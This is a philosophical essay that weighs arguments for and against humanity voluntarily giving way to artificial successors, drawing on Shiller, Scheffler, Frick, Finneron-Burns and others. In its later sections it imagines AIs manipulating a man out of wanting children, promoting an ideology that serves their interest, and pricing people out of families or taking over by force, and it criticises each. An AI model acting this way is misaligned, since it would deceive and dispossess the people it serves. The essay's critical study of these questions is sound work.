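Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own peaceful extinction so that artificial creatures can have the planet's resources. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, friendship and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out the worst human traits. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, so people grow frail, want things they can't have and are often cruel. Artificial creatures could be kind, wise and permanently healthy.

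He also needs a moral principle, his *Future Beneficence Principle*, on which we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations whenever this takes a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He derives it from a principle that many people already accept, that we must not benefit ourselves in ways that reduce the well-being of future generations far more than they increase ours. Suppose a country burns coal for another fifty years to stay rich. Its energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living there in 2200 will be different individuals from those a cleaner policy would have produced. Most of us still think the country did wrong, even though none of those people would have been better off under the cleaner policy, since they wouldn't have existed.

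Shiller asks why it should be wrong to make the future worse but optional to make it better. In everyday life we can tell the two apart, since stealing a man's bicycle makes him worse off and failing to buy him one doesn't. But when each policy produces different people, no individual's well-being goes up or down, and we are only choosing between two possible populations, one better off than the other. A ban on lowering well-being then forbids choosing the worse-off population, which is the same as requiring us to choose the better-off one. He adds that most policies with long-term effects do some good and some harm, so if only the harm counted, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

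From there he reaches replacement quickly:

1. Human lives are much less good than lives could be.
2. With good design, artificial creatures could have lives much closer to the best possible.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good if we spent them on these creatures.
4. Replacing ourselves needn't cost existing people much, and every later generation would benefit.
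5. So once we can make such creatures, we should bring about the end of the human race and leave our resources to them.

Shiller calls this conclusion the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. He compares it to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents who can choose between possible children should have the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller requires the successors' lives to be significantly better than ours, so greater numbers alone would not be enough. Hendrycks, by contrast, describes the temptation to replace each expensive, fragile human with many digital minds that are merely contented.

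Shiller says nobody may force replacement on existing people, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end when one generation has artificial creatures instead of children, or it could dwindle. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become about eight million in 300 years, and the last would die after roughly a thousand years. Shiller thinks the last people need not feel lonely, since they would have one another and their "artificial progeny". He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but not that anyone has a duty to take part, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people have natural children.

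### His replies, and the places to resist

Some people think imperfection makes life better, because an achievement is worth little if we couldn't have failed. Shiller partly agrees, but thinks evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy getting out of debt. If some failure is good for artificial creatures, their designers can include it, such as gambling problems or bad luck in love.

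Others would rather use medicine to improve humans. He replies that building new creatures from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't built for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. A third objection is that people add to the world's diversity, as pandas do. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people, and that we could keep a few small human communities if the species has value in itself. This is a large concession, because humanity wouldn't be extinct if some human villages remained.

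Shiller accepts that readers may find his conclusion unwelcome enough to reject one of his premises, and suggests three ways to do so. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. Shiller finds this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing, but points out that it only postpones the moral question until we understand minds better. They could also claim that people have some value that nothing artificial could replace, or take what he considers the extreme view that we owe future generations very little.

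Shiller's derivation of the principle is also open to doubt. We might condemn the coal-burning country because anyone who lives there in 2200 will be entitled to safe air and enough food, and the country has made sure that they won't get them. That explanation works whoever those people are, and it doesn't require us to create whoever would be happiest. A couple who can give a daughter a decent life do nothing wrong by having her, even if a laboratory could have used the same money to create someone happier. Shiller could reply that if two futures were both decent and one was far better, we should surely choose the better one if we lost nothing by it. Perhaps we should, but his own principle applies only if existing people would sacrifice little, and several philosophers have given reasons to think they might sacrifice more.

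### Who could complain

Shiller relies on earlier work for the claim that an early end to humanity isn't bad in itself. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. Our species will end eventually, whatever we do. If all we wanted was a large number of happy lives, it wouldn't matter whether they were lived all at once or over a million years.

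Lenman treats the wish for successors as a personal concern. People want to leave behind something they value, and they usually do so by having children. This gives them a reason to want humanity to continue for a while, though that reason can be outweighed if their descendants would suffer badly. AI successors might satisfy an engineer who had spent her life building them and was proud of them, but not her sister who wanted a granddaughter.

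Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches the question by asking who would have a complaint. She is a contractualist, which means that she judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four things that might make extinction wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- rational life and civilisation would be lost;
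- existing people would suffer pain or death;
- it would cause various psychological traumas.

She accepts only the last two, because only people who exist can object. A childless last generation by definition involves no pain or early death, so on her account the wrong would have to lie in the psychological harm of knowing about the extinction, or in how people came to be childless. AI successors could address the psychological harm if they really kept people company and gave them some hope for the future.

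Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in this kind of contractualism prevents us from giving weight to the interests of merely possible people, and that Finneron-Burns needs a further argument for excluding them. If so, the interests of the granddaughter who is never born may have some weight. But the interests of possible AIs with feelings presumably would too, and those AIs could object to a human future that left no room for them. Giving weight to merely possible beings could therefore help Shiller as easily as his opponents.

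### Knowing that nobody will follow

This kind of replacement could cause great psychological harm. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how we would live if we knew that human life would end soon after our own deaths. His most relevant example is P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and nobody has had a baby for over 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but people sink into apathy and despair, and the government opens pornography shops because even sex has lost its appeal.

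Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon and that world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, but we would regard the same number of deaths as a catastrophe if no one were being born. So in some ways it matters more to us that people we will never meet come into existence than that we and our friends survive.

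Barnett remarks that everyone alive will be replaced anyway. People may find ordinary succession bearable partly because they expect other people to follow them. If so, their acceptance of it can't show that they would accept a future without people.

Perhaps James's characters despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to last. Scheffler considers this and doubts that people who had always known they would be the last would do better. He thinks they would probably lack confidence from the start. But all of this is speculation, as he says himself, and neither his examples nor James's novel includes AI successors. How much difference they would make depends on what people care about:

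- A cure for cancer would be useless to AIs. The last people would need it for another century, so research would still be worthwhile for most of that time.
- A novelist could write for AI readers, provided that they were conscious and took an interest.
- A Welsh speaker might teach AIs the language, but could reasonably feel that Welsh had died with the last person to learn it from her mother.
- Physicists could hand over unsolved problems, though they might see little point in starting work on something that an AI would finish by Thursday.

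AIs might do better at remembering people. Scheffler thinks we find it comforting to leave behind friends and relatives who knew us, because the future then seems less like a gathering of strangers. He says explicitly that they needn't be our biological descendants. He has people in mind, but an AI that had been a woman's friend for fifty years might count if it cared about her and went on thinking of her. It is less clear whether it would comfort her to leave the world to several billion AIs that had never met her. Most people who will outlive us are strangers too, but we at least assume that they will fall in love and worry about money, as we do.

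People who chose to be childless might also cope better with being the last generation than people who became infertile. Many childless people today live happily, but in a world where others have children, and some of them are teachers or aunts. Even if the last generation found enough worthwhile things to do and their lives went well overall, they could still be right to regret that nobody would follow them. So we can't assume that their loss would be as small as Shiller supposes.

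### The value of humanity itself

Johann Frick's objection to replacement would still apply even if the last people were cheerful. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. The first is to increase the number of happy lives, which happy AIs would do just as well if their lives counted. The second is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the right response to that value is to want humanity to survive. This doesn't commit us to making the population as large as possible, just as treasuring the Great Sphinx doesn't commit us to building more sphinxes.

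People die, so humanity can't last the way a statue does. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. On Frick's view, a last generation that had no children would let humanity die out, even if everyone in it lived a long and healthy life.

AI successors would only partly meet Frick's concern. Much of what he finds special about humanity is abilities such as reasoning, using language, responding to moral arguments and making music, and AIs might have all of them. In one of his examples, generations of humans follow one another with no knowledge that anyone lived before them. He says that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. AIs that knew human history and continued human sciences might preserve some of what those humans had lost. But someone who values a thing for its own sake usually wants that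 thing to continue, and wouldn't be satisfied with a better replacement. For example, a couple who love their old dog wouldn't exchange it for a cleverer puppy.

In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because we feel a kinship with our own kind that we wouldn't feel with machines. By this definition, humanity would end if AIs replaced everyone, however talented the AIs were. It would also end if a virus made everyone too stupid for science or art, or if only one couple survived. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out with no successors. That conclusion doesn't follow from her definition, though the definition may be a good one. If AIs could be happy, their happiness would be worth something even if nobody called it human.

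Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that all theories that add a special value of humanity to the welfare of future lives inevitably run into conflicts. One such conflict might arise if humanity's survival required every future person to be miserable. Humanity's special value would be a reason to keep it going, while the welfare of those people would be a reason to let it end. Frick would answer that we have reason to want humanity to flourish, not merely survive. That resolves the case of the miserable future but not Shiller's case, in which humans would flourish and their replacements would flourish more. There, we would have to decide how much extra happiness would outweigh the loss of humanity, and nobody seems to have a good way of measuring that.

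*Unfinished Business*, which develops an idea of the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's, gives another reason for regret. It suggests that it would be unfortunate for humanity to end soon because important business would remain undone, which is a separate reason from the loss of many happy lives. AIs could finish our physics for us. But if the business includes people learning to treat one another justly, nobody else can finish it, just as a neighbour can't make up two brothers' quarrel for them.

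There can be a complaint against replacement even when everyone lives a full life. It is weaker than a murder victim's complaint, because Frick's reason to preserve humanity doesn't give anyone the right to make a woman have a child. If nobody wanted children after thinking carefully about it, people who regretted the end of humanity could try to persuade others to have them, but would have no right to do more.

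### How free the childlessness would be

Shiller's ban on force is a good start, but people can end up childless against their wishes without anyone forbidding births. In South Korea, women were having about 0.75 children each in 2024. At that rate, each generation would be little more than a third as large as the one before. South Koreans never voted for this decline, and many young Koreans blame the cost of housing and education, and long working hours.

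Suppose a woman loses her job to AI at 28 and receives just enough to live on alone. She would like two children but can't afford them. Nobody has threatened her, yet she is childless because she lost her income, and if she lost it against her will, she has been dispossessed. Her case would be different if she had plenty of money and preferred sailing to having children. A rough test to distinguish the two cases would be to offer everyone enough income to raise a family and see how many more children they had. Even a generous payment might not be enough to raise a family if AI successors owned most of the land and kept raising the rent.

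Persuasion is harder to judge. An AI might give a man honest reasons against having children, and he might agree with them. It might also have spent ten years learning what worries him and brought those worries up whenever he seemed to want children. The independent advice that courts expect before someone makes a large gift would help here too. Persuasion could also come from a movement. Chin and colleagues mention Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. They think an ideology urging people to let AIs set humanity's goals might soon catch on. People are free to join such a movement and have no children because of it, but an AI that promoted it would have an obvious interest in the result.

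AI companions could lead to human replacement without anyone arguing for it. A man who prefers an AI partner to any woman he has met wrongs nobody by staying with it. Monks and nuns have long given up having families for reasons that other people found strange. But a company that could foresee a steep fall in births might sell companions that made users less interested in other people, because that kept them paying. Humanity could then go extinct even though each user had chosen only a companion. The company could reduce the problem by building companions that encouraged users to meet people, although it would presumably lose some customers.

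Whatever the reason for the childlessness, people should be able to change their minds, but the last generation could do so only for a limited time. A girl born this year could have a child until her mid-forties. If nobody had a child in that time, humanity would be unable to recover about 45 years from now, unless it had frozen eggs or embryos and some way to bring a baby to birth. The youngest people might live for another 70 years, so the decision would become final long before they knew what the rest of their lives would be like.

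They would also depend on their AI successors more completely than old people have ever depended on anyone. In 65 years nobody would be of working age. In 80 years everyone left would be at least 80, with no younger humans to nurse them, repair the water supply or take their side in court. We can assume for the sake of argument that the AIs would treat them well, but real people in this position would have to rely on that being true.

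If nobody used force, some people would almost certainly go on having children. Suppose 1% of the world's population did, and each couple raised three. Their population of 80 million would grow by half every generation and reach eight billion in about 340 years. Voluntary extinction therefore probably wouldn't happen, and a supporter of Shiller's thesis would have to decide how much of the Earth these families could have. Shiller suggests keeping a token number of people for the sake of diversity, but families who wanted to grow wouldn't stay that few unless someone made them. The resources he wants for artificial creatures could then come only from people who hadn't agreed to give them up. His own limits rule out taking those resources by force, so he would have to accept a planet that humans and AIs shared.

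### Heirs to a species that is already dying

The case for AI successors is easier to accept when humanity is going to end anyway. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should protect them from extinction. They would create artificial successors only if a slow disaster, such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses, was about to kill everyone. Humanoid robots would study particular people and learn to imitate their voices, habits, tastes and affections. An algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on, so the robots might inherit our fondness for music but not our violence.

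These robots would probably not be conscious, though they might behave generously without feeling generous. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that the robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about people, but consider that better than preserving nothing. The robots could also try to restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution until something like human beings existed again. If life had survived elsewhere on Earth, they might have less to do, but it would still take a long time.

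Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that with this plan Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the money and effort might be better spent on preventing the disaster. They had suggested that a network of artificial successors might stop a superintelligent AI that had turned against people. Erler answers that a network strong enough to protect the successors would presumably be strong enough to save humanity too. He grants that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

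He also doubts that successors without consciousness would be worth much. He says few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote novels or played the piano brilliantly in our sleep. A world of unconscious machines that kept improving at science and chess seems hardly more valuable. He thinks the plan would be much more attractive if the successors were conscious, and better still if people could survive as them by transferring their minds to machines. He calls this a "benign" form of extinction, because the species would disappear but its members would survive. Their survival would depend on a disputed theory of what makes someone the same person, and a copy that remembered being you might be somebody else.

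The robots in this plan wouldn't displace anybody, because they would take over only what people were about to lose. An heir who moves into a dying woman's house does her no harm, and she might be glad that someone will look after it. The same could be true of AIs that outlived a last generation which had freely chosen not to have children. But if the AIs had priced people out of having families, or charmed them out of it, they would have helped cause the extinction they benefited from, and they couldn't defend themselves by saying that humanity was dying out anyway.

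### Successors worth leaving the world to

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thinks a future without humans might be acceptable under certain conditions. He describes two extreme possibilities. In the good one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully beside people for a while and then settle the galaxy. Humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". In the bad one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paper clips.

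He wants successors to be conscious, since a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to one enormous mind, and he hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity, though none of this is guaranteed. An AI whose only goal was to make paper clips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it would have no use for music. He doesn't expect people to solve the problem by merging with AIs either. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone, but after that the human no longer helped.

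Even if AIs met all these conditions, he would object to their taking over by force. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens may be conscious, artistic and cleverer than we are, but we would still be right to stop them if we could. Similarly, Native Americans were not being racist when they wanted English colonists not to wipe them out. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any value in the newcomers' superiority.

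His good future allows people to die out because they prefer machines to one another, and he should be stricter about how they came to have that preference. Otherwise his conditions fit the childless last generation fairly well. They rule out robbery and killing, and they require that there be somebody worth leaving the world to. He expects that AIs which meet these conditions won't appear by default, and that building them will take the same kind of work as building AIs we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. For a last generation, most of that work would have to be finished before the youngest women were too old to have children. If people found out later that their successors felt nothing, or didn't intend to keep their promises, it would be too late to have children instead.
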